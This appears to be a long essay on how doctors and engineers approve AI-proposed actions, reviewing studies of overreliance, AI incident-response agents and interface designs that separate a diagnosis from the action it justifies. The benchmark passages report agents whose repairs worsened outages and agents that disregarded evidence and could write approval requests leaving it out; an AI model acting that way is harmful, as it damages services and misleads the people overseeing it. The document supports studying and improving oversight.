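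The explanations in the intensive-care experiment were also unlike the convincing diagnosis in the small hospital. They covered how the recommended dose scored against alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the facts about the patient that most influenced the AI, and the past cases the AI learned most from. None of them explained what was wrong with the patient, and the doctors knew about the sepsis from the start. The experiment shows that doctors can judge a dose separately from a diagnosis they accept, but it didn't test whether a more persuasive account of the illness would have weakened that judgment. The group's 2023 experiment with written cases has the same limitation.

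It probably also helped that the researchers asked the doctors directly whether they would stop the AI's dose, so the doctors had to judge its safety separately. A doctor who sees an "Approve" button under a paragraph about a blocked artery could press it mainly to agree that the artery is blocked.

Perhaps the doctors' most important advantage was that they chose a dose before seeing the AI's. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians making similar decisions about fluid and vasopressors, found that those who already had a plan often treated matching AI output as confirmation. Less often, clinicians without a plan adopted the AI's. Rieger and Manzey tested the effect of this order directly in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each luggage X-ray. An aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when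 its advice came after the person's own assessment.

Choosing a treatment before seeing the AI's proposal protects a patient only if the doctor's own choice is sound. The intensive-care doctors had examined their patients and read the handover notes before they chose a dose. If the doctor in the small hospital looks only at the electrocardiogram and writes down "tenecteplase", the AI's proposal will match, and the doctor will have even less reason to open the chart.

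## Approving a software fix proposed by an AI

Engineers who run online services increasingly get the same kind of request as the doctor in the small hospital. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a service failure into four stages: noticing it, assigning it to a team, diagnosing it and mitigating it. An AI agent, which can run commands as well as write text, can now attempt all four by itself, but a company may still want an engineer to approve any change to the live service. The engineer then sees the AI's diagnosis, called the root cause, followed by a proposed fix.

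### A correct root cause and a damaging fix

In this hypothetical case, a web service starts failing about 3 percent of its users' requests one night.

1. An alert starts the agent, which reads the logs (the records that programs write as they run). It finds that servers keep running out of memory and restarting.
2. The agent looks at the memory graphs and sees that the climb began when release 42 went live that evening.
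3. It compares the code of releases 41 and 42 and finds a new store of user sessions that never deletes anything.
4. It reports that release 42 leaks memory, proposes going back to release 41, and waits.
5. The engineer on call reads the report next to an "Approve" button.

The engineer carefully checks the memory graph and the faulty lines of code, agrees with the agent and approves the rollback to release 41. But release 42 had also converted the customer records to a format that release 41 can't read, so nearly every request now fails. Memory use stops climbing because release 41 doesn't contain the leaking session store. Anyone watching only the memory graph would think the fix had worked, as the pilots at Kegworth did when the shuddering stopped.

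In the approval rule, p (the chance that the diagnosis is right) was close to 1, and e (the chance that the action works if the diagnosis is right) was close to 0. The engineer checked only evidence about p. To estimate e, she needed the list of database changes that came with release 42, and no memory graph would have led her to it. She could have safely restarted the servers on a schedule until someone repaired the session store.

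The false belief here is that going back is safe, and the agent might never write it down. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a way to find false beliefs in the reasoning of coding agents. The researchers work out what edit would make a wrong patch pass its tests, then look for claims that, if corrected, would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. In this example, they would find nothing wrong with the claims about memory.

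### How often agents get only one of the two right

Clark, Su and colleagues scored diagnosis and repair separately in *SREGym* (2026), a set of 90 simulated failures in running systems. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist, and its grades agreed with a human expert's on 95 percent of a sample. The repair counts only if the system recovers.

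The published success rates for runs without unrelated disturbances are enough to work out how often each of the four combinations occurred.

| Agent and model | Both right | Right diagnosis, failed fix | Wrong diagnosis, working fix | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 20% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 7% | 24% | 15% |
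| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 13% | 13% | 47% |

Even in runs where the diagnosis was right, the fix failed fairly often, between about one time in nine and one time in three, depending on the agent.

A correct diagnosis is still good evidence for the fix. Codex repaired the system 76 percent of the time after a correct diagnosis and 35 percent of the time after a wrong one, so an engineer who confirms the root cause should become more willing to approve. That alone isn't carry-over. But if a bad change would do nine times as much harm as a good one would do good, the action threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90 percent. Even when the engineer is certain of the cause, a 76 percent chance of success is well below that threshold.

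An engineer would have to judge an agent's first proposal, and the success rates probably overstate how often that proposal would work, because these agents acted without approval and could try again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 1.88 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. But a failed fix may do nothing, so the table doesn't show how often an agent would have caused damage.

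Every agent diagnosed faults less accurately when unrelated disturbances were present. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it. An agent that writes its approval request from its own conclusions may leave that evidence out, so the engineer would see a coherent explanation of the wrong fault without the evidence against it.

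It can also be hard to tell whether a fix worked. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, repeatedly restarting programs clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. Their own checks include testing whether users' requests succeed, which would have exposed the bad rollback in the example.

#### Many faults at once

Agents did far worse at repair in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), where about 60 faults arrived over an hour and six or so were active at any time. The agent that was best at locating faults found the responsible service and component for 49 percent of them, but it repaired under 2 percent while they were still active. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent.

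That gap is weaker evidence about the quality of the fixes than it seems. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and the agents got a turn every two minutes, so a good fix could easily come too late. In one case the fault was a bad software version, and the fix was to go back to the previous one. Claude Code identified the affected service, then tried two useless configuration changes and a third change that the safety rules blocked. It reached the right fix two minutes before the fault expired, too late for the service to recover.

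In a more troubling case, an agent retrieved data from the live system and used it to plan repairs. Running on Kimi K2.5, it located 40 percent of the faults, repaired none, and left users with about 50 percent more failed or slow requests than if nobody had done anything. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method did slightly better than doing nothing. An engineer who judged the Kimi version by its diagnoses would have had little warning that its attempted repairs would make things worse.

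*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations by AI agents and found that even when the agents located the right fault, they often failed to reconstruct how it spread between services. An engineer deciding on a fix needs that information because a change to one service can break others that depend on it.

The models in these benchmarks are no longer the newest, and current ones would probably score higher. But their remaining bad fixes won't necessarily be easier for an engineer to spot.

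### Patches with and without an explanation

None of those agents had a human reviewer. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang and colleagues (2023) gave people a patch (a proposed change to the code) and asked whether it was correct. Their system used ChatGPT to guess at the cause of a bug, tested each guess by running the code in a debugger, and then wrote a patch. The explanation showed the guesses, the tests and the values the program had produced.

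Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six patches, three of them with the explanation. They also saw the original code and the test that had exposed the bug. Every patch made that test pass, but a third were still wrong.

Explanations made people more accurate on seven of the 12 patches and less accurate on two. On the real-world bugs, accuracy rose for five of the six patches, including both incorrect ones, and reviews took about as long as before. This counts against the idea that a diagnosis generally makes people approve bad fixes.

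The approval rates are weak evidence. Each patch had about ten reviewers, only half of whom saw the explanation, so one reviewer's decision changes a patch's approval rate in either group by about 20 percentage points.

One of the two wrong real-world patches came with a very poor explanation. The system tested its guesses at lines of code that never ran, got no results and started to suggest that the test was at fault. Only 16 percent of reviewers found the explanation helpful, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, because they could see how little evidence supported it. A more fluent system might have produced the same patch with a plausible explanation, and reviewers would not have seen how weak the evidence was.

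Something like this may have happened on one of the artificial bugs, where reviewers who saw the explanation were less accurate. Those who judged the patch wrongly had accepted the reasoning without much scrutiny. On the other patch where accuracy fell, the explanation made reviewers more cautious, and they wanted more information before deciding.

Kang and colleagues also found that only one of the six professionals was satisfied with the system, compared with more than half of the students. The professionals wanted information about the remediation, specifically explanations that connected the patch to what the software was supposed to do. An accurate account of why a program crashed can leave out what the new code will do to a customer's order.

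The debugger's results probably helped because reviewers could use them as evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its review of research from outside software: sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard et al. suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

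#### Wrong explanations and wrong patches

AI explanations of software repairs have often been wrong. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), experienced programmers judged 1,756 explanations from three repair systems and rated 69 percent incorrect. The share ranged from 57 percent for a system using GPT-4o to 88 percent for one using a small, older model. Those models are well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

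In one of their examples, a program returned a piece of stored text without first checking that there was any. One system explained the bug correctly and added the check. Another wrongly blamed the way the program handled short texts, and its patch was also wrong, although it passed every available test. A reviewer who relied on the tests would have approved that patch, but one who understood the code might have noticed the error in the explanation.

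The researchers built a tool that looks for such errors by having the model explain repairs to altered versions of the program and checking whether the explanations contradict each other. On average, 92 percent of the explanations the tool flagged were wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong ones. It would not help with the memory leak, because that explanation was right.

#### Choosing between two patches

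More recent work on reviewers is larger but addresses a different question. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals each looked at four real security flaws. For each flaw, they chose between a patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which passed the relevant tests. The participants did not know that an AI had written either patch.

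Apart from correctness, people favoured patches that kept the software's existing functions, looked easy to install and made it clear how they removed the flaw. The preference for clarity could be sensible, since a reviewer can't check a patch they don't understand. It could also lead people to choose a harmful patch because it is clear. We can't tell which from this experiment, because participants had to choose one of the two patches.

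The questionnaire had separate questions about whether each patch removed the flaw and whether it preserved the code's existing behavior. The second question might have helped the engineer with the memory leak.

After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that this was their reason. So being told who wrote a fix can change whether people accept it, even when the diagnosis and the code stay the same.

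*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) has the closest design to the one needed here. The assertions it studied are lines of code that state what must be true when a function finishes. The 86 participants judged correct and incorrect assertions, which came with an exact comment, an incorrect one, one that said too much or too little, or none. The researchers therefore varied the code and its explanation independently. However, the comments explained what the assertions meant rather than diagnosing a fault, and the assertions didn't repair anything.

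None of these experiments varies the diagnosis and the fix independently. The test used for the heart attack would also work for the memory leak, with rolling back to release 41 as the wrong fix and repairing the session store as the right one.

### Reviewing a plan and then its actions

An engineer may have to approve a plan first and then each command. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this arrangement with everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. The 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

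Three of the six plans had flaws. The table covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans and so all judged the same text. It shows how many of them trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The last column shows how often the agent then succeeded with no human involvement.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
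| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more wary, if anything. The researchers attribute the trust in flawed plans to their plausibility. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that the default plans "looked fine".

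Some of that trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan usually led to the right result even though it was flawed by the experts' standard. The currency plan never led to the right result. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this limit, but five in six people still trusted the plan.

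The trip to Japan is the closest case here to a correct diagnosis followed by a wrong action. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could approve or change each action, the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent, which still left more than three-quarters wrong.

We can't attribute this to belief in the plan, because every participant saw a plausible one. Comparing an itinerary with a long list of places, dates and prices is also tedious, so people might have skipped it even after seeing a bad plan.

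Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgment of them. Editing raised the share of correct currency results from zero to only 10 to 13 percent, and it made the sound plans slightly worse on average. Giving people two things to approve was not enough to lower overreliance here, although splitting a task can do so.

### Approval rates and incidents at work

Of the 124 participants in that experiment who could intervene in the actions, 114 did so at least once, but they still missed errors. A log showing that reviewers sometimes refuse or change a request is therefore weak evidence that they catch the bad ones.

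An overall approval rate has a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends 1,000 requests and 50 of them are harmful.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the harmful requests | 95% | 0 |
| Misses two in five harmful requests | 97% | 20 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 50 |

A company whose approval rate rose from 95 to 97 percent might not investigate. To find out whether engineers were approving bad fixes, it would have to review a sample of the approved requests or insert some bad ones. The time between request and approval might also help, because engineers can finish sooner by checking less, like the plant operators whose aid carried out a repair once they confirmed it.

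Incident reports could show whether any of this happens outside experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The number of incidents involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall. The count covers every kind of AI, in fields from medicine to law, and includes only reported incidents.

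Business Insider reported in March 2026 that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. Clark and colleagues cite the report as evidence that AI-generated code is already causing outages at major services. The report is a press account of the outages, not a finding by Amazon about why anyone approved a change. An AI can also cause an outage without convincing anyone of a diagnosis, for instance if nobody reviewed its code.

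An incident would count as carry-over only if the diagnosis of the root cause was correct, a competent engineer would have rejected the fix, and there was some sign that the diagnosis led someone to approve the fix. Public incident reports could provide evidence for the first two conditions. Tran and colleagues extracted the root cause, mitigation and timeline of each failure from reports by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A company would also have to save the AI's request as the engineer saw it, and a record of what the engineer opened before approving it, to provide evidence for the third.

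## Interfaces that separate the diagnosis from the action

In the small hospital, one "Approve" button covers both the diagnosis of a clot and the drug to treat it. Researchers have proposed several interfaces that could separate these judgments, though most were designed only to stop people from following AI advice blindly. The table describes seven designs, the weakness each mainly addresses, and the AI errors people faced in the tests.

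| Design | What the person sees, in order | Weakness it addresses | AI errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The case, then the AI's answer once the person has recorded a judgment | Seeing the diagnosis first | Wrong diagnoses, and unsafe doses in one simulation |
| Withholding the action | The AI's diagnosis, then its action once the person has proposed one | Carry-over | No direct test |
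| Evidence without a recommendation | Possible answers, with evidence for and against each | Persuasive explanations | No test on wrong treatments |
| Continuous support | Facts and warnings, before and during an emergency | Not checking the action | A poor choice of airport |
| Pauses and prompts | The AI's answer, with a delay, warning or question | Not checking the action | Wrong diagnoses and flawed writing plans |
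| Splitting the task | Small questions, which the AI combines into an answer | Persuasive explanations | Wrong answers to test questions |
| Material for checking | The AI's diagnosis, with confirmed examples of it | Persuasive explanations | Wrong diagnoses |

Of these tests, only the intensive-care simulation and the experiment with pilots combined a problem that everyone understood correctly with a clearly bad action.

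### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

A hospital can show the doctor the tracing and the chart, ask for a diagnosis, and only then show the AI's diagnosis. The mammography and veterinary experiments gave mixed results on whether this order protects people from wrong advice, and it can also make them reject good advice.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found in two experiments that doctors were less accurate when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's than when they saw the AI's answer first. Twelve radiologists read 240 knee scans, and 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms. The simulated AI was right on about 80 percent of the scans and 70 percent of the electrocardiograms.

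When an AI is right 70 percent of the time, deciding first maintains average accuracy only if it makes doctors reject wrong answers at a sufficiently higher rate than correct ones. If it makes them reject one more in every 100 correct answers, it must also make them reject at least 2.3 more in every 100 wrong ones (0.7/0.3). A hospital might still accept lower average accuracy if the errors prevented are the deadly ones.

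Deciding first need not take longer. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) note in *If I Had All the Time in the World* that the veterinary radiologists in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues were equally fast in both orders. But time was a common worry among the six Danish eye specialists to whom Bach and colleagues showed a prototype with three safeguards: hearing the patient's story first, justifying the decision, and considering the opposite. Denmark had 383 eye specialists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 each. An extra 30 seconds per patient would take each specialist about 15 hours a year if every patient came once. The specialists thought the safeguards would be more valuable in complex cases, so a hospital could reserve them for those.

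Recording a diagnosis first doesn't protect the man with the earlier brain bleed. His doctor would have to commit to a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation, as the intensive-care doctors did in Festor and colleagues' study. But that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's dose first, so we can't tell how much committing first helped.

### Withholding the action

The system could also give its diagnosis straight away but withhold its drug recommendation until the doctor has proposed a treatment. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes an early, related design in which the user proposes a decision or course of action, and the software then reviews it, points out risks and suggests alternatives.

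This design addresses carry-over more directly than the others, because the doctor has to think about treatment before there is anything to approve. The doctor also still benefits from a good diagnosis. The cockpit experiments give the design some indirect support, since wrong status displays did less harm than wrong commands. No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence with a correct diagnosis and a wrong action.

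The design still fails if the doctor proposes tenecteplase out of habit and the AI agrees. The AI may agree because, if it overlooked the brain bleed when choosing the drug, it will probably overlook it again when reviewing the doctor's choice. Separate software that compares the chart with the drug's contraindications would be safer, since that check doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning about the heart.

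A review can also cause harm when the doctor is right. People seemed to lose the protection of deciding first when they read explanations against their first choice. A doctor who had correctly typed "transfer to the heart unit" might change the decision after reading a fluent argument that the journey would take too long.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the AI's recommendation. In what he calls "evaluative AI", the person chooses a hypothesis to examine and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to choose one. A persuasive explanation should do less harm if it doesn't favor one answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the idea on skin cancer images, showing users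 which features count for and against each diagnosis.

The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone, although they also rejected slightly more good advice than they did with a recommendation. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer, and many engaged with it only superficially.

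For the approval problem, it matters a great deal which hypotheses the system offers. Le and colleagues built their display on the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. Its usual form is:

weight = log₂ [P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the fact is irrelevant. The table gives invented weights for two facts about the man in the small hospital.

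| Fact | "A clot is blocking the artery" | "The drug will do more good than harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the tracing | +4 | +3 |
| Earlier bleed in the brain | 0 | −6 |

The +4 is based on the assumption that 80 percent of patients with a clot have this pattern, compared with 5 percent of those without, a ratio of 16. Earlier brain bleeds are equally rare in both groups, so a bleed has a weight of zero. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the patients whom the drug would help has had such a bleed, compared with 64 in 1,000 of those whom it would harm. The ratio is then 1/64, and the weight is −6.

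A system that compares diagnoses would therefore be right to treat the bleed as irrelevant, and might leave it off the screen. If the system instead compared giving the drug, transferring the man and waiting, the same calculation would put the bleed at the top.

#### Examples for comparison

An AI can also name a diagnosis and supply material for checking it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats. In the new format, the AI's diagnosis came with four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as showing that condition. The AI was wrong about a third of the cases.

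| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with an optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples gave the highest accuracy when the AI was right, but their five-point lead over the bare diagnosis could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. Physicians did badly on the X-rays the AI got wrong even without its help, so those cases were probably hard, and a low score on them doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone.

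The examples all showed the condition that the AI had named, so the physician had no examples of a rival diagnosis to compare them with, as with the similar images in the mole experiment. To check a proposed drug, it would help to see its contraindications next to the relevant lines of the chart. The prescribing rules in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues are weak evidence that this might work.

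### Pilots choosing where to land

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a design that supports pilots' own reasoning from the situation towards a decision. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots had to choose another airport when they couldn't continue to their destination. They all had a tablet showing a table of nearby airports, with the weather and runways at each and the fuel they would have left on arrival.

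Eight pilots had only this table, which appeared when the emergency began. Eight others got the table and up to three recommended airports at the same point. Another eight had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, during both normal flight and the emergency, so they could plan ahead. It gave no recommendations. The last eight had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

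In the most relevant case, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not account for that traffic. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed.

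Everyone knew the problem, and only the proposed solution was poor. As with the brain bleed, the missing fact was not in the AI's message.

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots made this mistake significantly more often with recommendations than with the table alone. The other differences could be due to chance, and groups of eight are too small to rank the three AI versions. Two pilots with recommendations avoided Hanover because they thought of the traffic. Both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

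Continuous support probably misled some pilots as well. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Pilots who considered the runways harmless still found the red hard to ignore. Highlighting can therefore steer people towards an action even when the system doesn't recommend one.

The design did not slow pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. Many of them had already chosen an airport for such an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed it. This saves time when the plan is good, but a bad recommendation that matched a pilot's bad plan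 would confirm it just as quickly.

Some pilots suggested that the system recommend an airport only after they had made their own choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet so that the first officer can speak freely: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy."

The interface also made a large difference in the older flight-planning experiment, in which some pilots received poor routes around a storm. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan.

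### Pauses and questions

Adding a step that makes people stop and think takes less work than redesigning the whole system. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such steps, called cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait for the AI's answer or decide for themselves before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these steps than when the AI explained its recommendations, though people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. People also gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes, so a hospital that chose an interface by asking its doctors might reject the most useful one.

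A delay gives a doctor time to check but no guidance on what to check, so the doctor could spend it rereading the paragraph about the clot. The accuracy figures and traffic lights in the June 2026 trial of behavioural nudges raised physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 points, but the trial didn't test whether these nudges would have stopped a wrong treatment.

A question can direct attention to the action, and its wording may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a planted flaw that carried through to the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a step of its plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group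 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who imagined a step failing accepted it most often. Participants still considered the question about failure more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by its popularity. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and none of the questions significantly increased mental effort.

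Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance, but they found a significant difference only between the two questions, not between either question and no question. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the question about assumptions to lower accuracy. But in that analysis people also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw results, so it may have mistakenly counted wrong answers as right. Either way, asking doctors about assumptions is worth trying, but it has not yet been shown to work.

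### Splitting the task into parts

If people answer only part of a question, they can contribute without reacting to an argument for the AI's overall answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine smaller ones. It sent the parts it was less than 80 percent sure about to people recruited online, then combined all the answers. It is unclear how independent these people were, because according to the paper's methods section they saw the AI's proposed answers, but according to its results section they worked without them.

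The researchers compared this with showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Splitting the task did not produce this difference in gains between right and wrong AI answers.

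But splitting helped on only some types of question. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and had no effect on detecting deception. These figures come from small numbers of questions, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

The method failed on deception, where people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was acting suspiciously. GPT-5-mini wrote questions about the subject of the conversation, such as its gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. An AI that divided up the heart attack case could similarly give the doctor six questions about the tracing and none about the drug.

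Sending a person only the parts where the AI has low confidence is also risky. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. A system with equally high confidence in the clot and the drug would never send the drug to the doctor for review. The hospital should therefore write its own question about the drug and have the system show it to the doctor every time.

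### One approval screen in two forms

The combined version of the small hospital's screen shows the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the drug in one message above a single button.

A separated form could work like this:

1. The doctor sees the tracing, the man's symptoms and the time they began, and records a likely diagnosis.
2. The AI's diagnosis appears with the evidence for it. The doctor accepts it, rejects it or marks it as uncertain. This doesn't authorise any treatment.
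3. The doctor enters a treatment.
4. The AI's proposed drug appears with a question: "Suppose the clot is certain. What would make tenecteplase unsafe for this man?" Below it are the drug's contraindications and any lines from the chart that bear on them.
5. Once the doctor has answered, the screen offers buttons to approve the drug, reject it or send the proposal back with a question.

The man has a clot, so the doctor rightly accepts the diagnosis in step 2. In step 3, the doctor may well type "tenecteplase". In step 4, the line about the brain bleed appears next to the contraindication it matches. The doctor rejects the drug and arranges a transfer.

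The key phrase is "suppose the clot is certain". It sets p to 1 in the approval rule, so only e (the action's chance of working) and the possible harm are left to judge. The same wording would suit the engineer with the memory leak: "Suppose release 42 leaks memory. What would make going back to release 41 unsafe?" The screen would then show the database changes that came with release 42.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues suggests another version, which asks which assumptions about the patient the treatment depends on. For this drug, one assumption is that he has never bled inside the skull. A hospital could test both wordings on the same cases.

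The separated screen could still fail, because after a few hundred uneventful requests doctors may answer "nothing" without reading, like the plant operators who opened the right readings but didn't take them in. Having the doctor select the chart line that settles each contraindication would make it harder to answer without reading. The screen should also show the original lines instead of an AI's statement that it found no contraindications, since the doctor might accept that statement without looking. An empty result should read "no record found", because a patient from another hospital may have had a bleed that this chart doesn't mention.

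#### When the extra steps are worth it

The extra steps take time, and they may make doctors refuse drugs that patients need. Let w be the share of proposed actions that are wrong. Suppose that the separated screen lowers the chance of approving a wrong action by a, and raises the chance of refusing a right one by r. With H as the harm of a wrong action, B as the benefit of a right one and c as the average cost of the delay, the screen is worth using when:

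w × a × H > (1 − w) × r × B + c

In an invented example, 5 percent of proposals are wrong, and the screen prevents 15 percent of possible wrong approvals but also loses 2 percent of right actions. If the delay does no harm, the screen is worth using only when H is more than about 2.5 times B. If the delay reduces the benefit by 1 percent of B per request, H must be more than about 3.9 times B.

A clot-dissolving drug can easily meet that condition, since it may cause a fatal brain bleed. Restarting a server usually can't, because the engineer can try something else if the restart fails. So it makes sense to keep the single button for actions that are reversible and do little harm if they fail, and use the separated screen for the others. Doctors would also see the extra questions less often, and might take them more seriously.

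### Planted-error drills

Whichever interface a hospital chooses, it needs to know whether its doctors catch bad proposals. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI's advice to see whether people notice, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. Before the drill, someone decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. Afterwards, the organisation checks whether the drill caused any harm and helps the people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning.

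A drill on real patients is safe only if someone can stop it before it does harm. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies, let doctors suspend them, or run them in a separate training environment. A drill about a heart attack at two in the morning should use the training environment. Drills may also make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they refuse good advice, so the hospital should also count how often staff refuse sound proposals.

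In Hunter and colleagues' worked example, a language model gives a wrong diagnosis with a convincing reason. Some drills should instead pair a correct diagnosis with a drug the patient can't have, because experience of one kind of failure did not protect the plant operators from another.

A few drills reveal little about any one person. A doctor who approves the wrong drug one time in five would still pass five drills in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The results are more useful for comparing two versions of a screen across a whole department.

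### European and American rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design these systems with an awareness that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", as Hunter and colleagues quote it. The people overseeing the systems must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article leaves the design of the screen to the provider, so a single approval button with a "Reject" option and a warning about overreliance could arguably comply.

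The American rules start from a different question, whether software counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out four conditions that software advising clinicians must meet to fall outside that definition. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work with medical information, support a clinician's judgment instead of directing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't primarily rely on them.

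The last condition comes closest to requiring a separate check. According to Katten, a law firm, the software should describe its inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and give context specific to the patient. A message could meet much of this condition by explaining the heart attack thoroughly, and nothing in Katten's summary calls for a separate decision about the drug.

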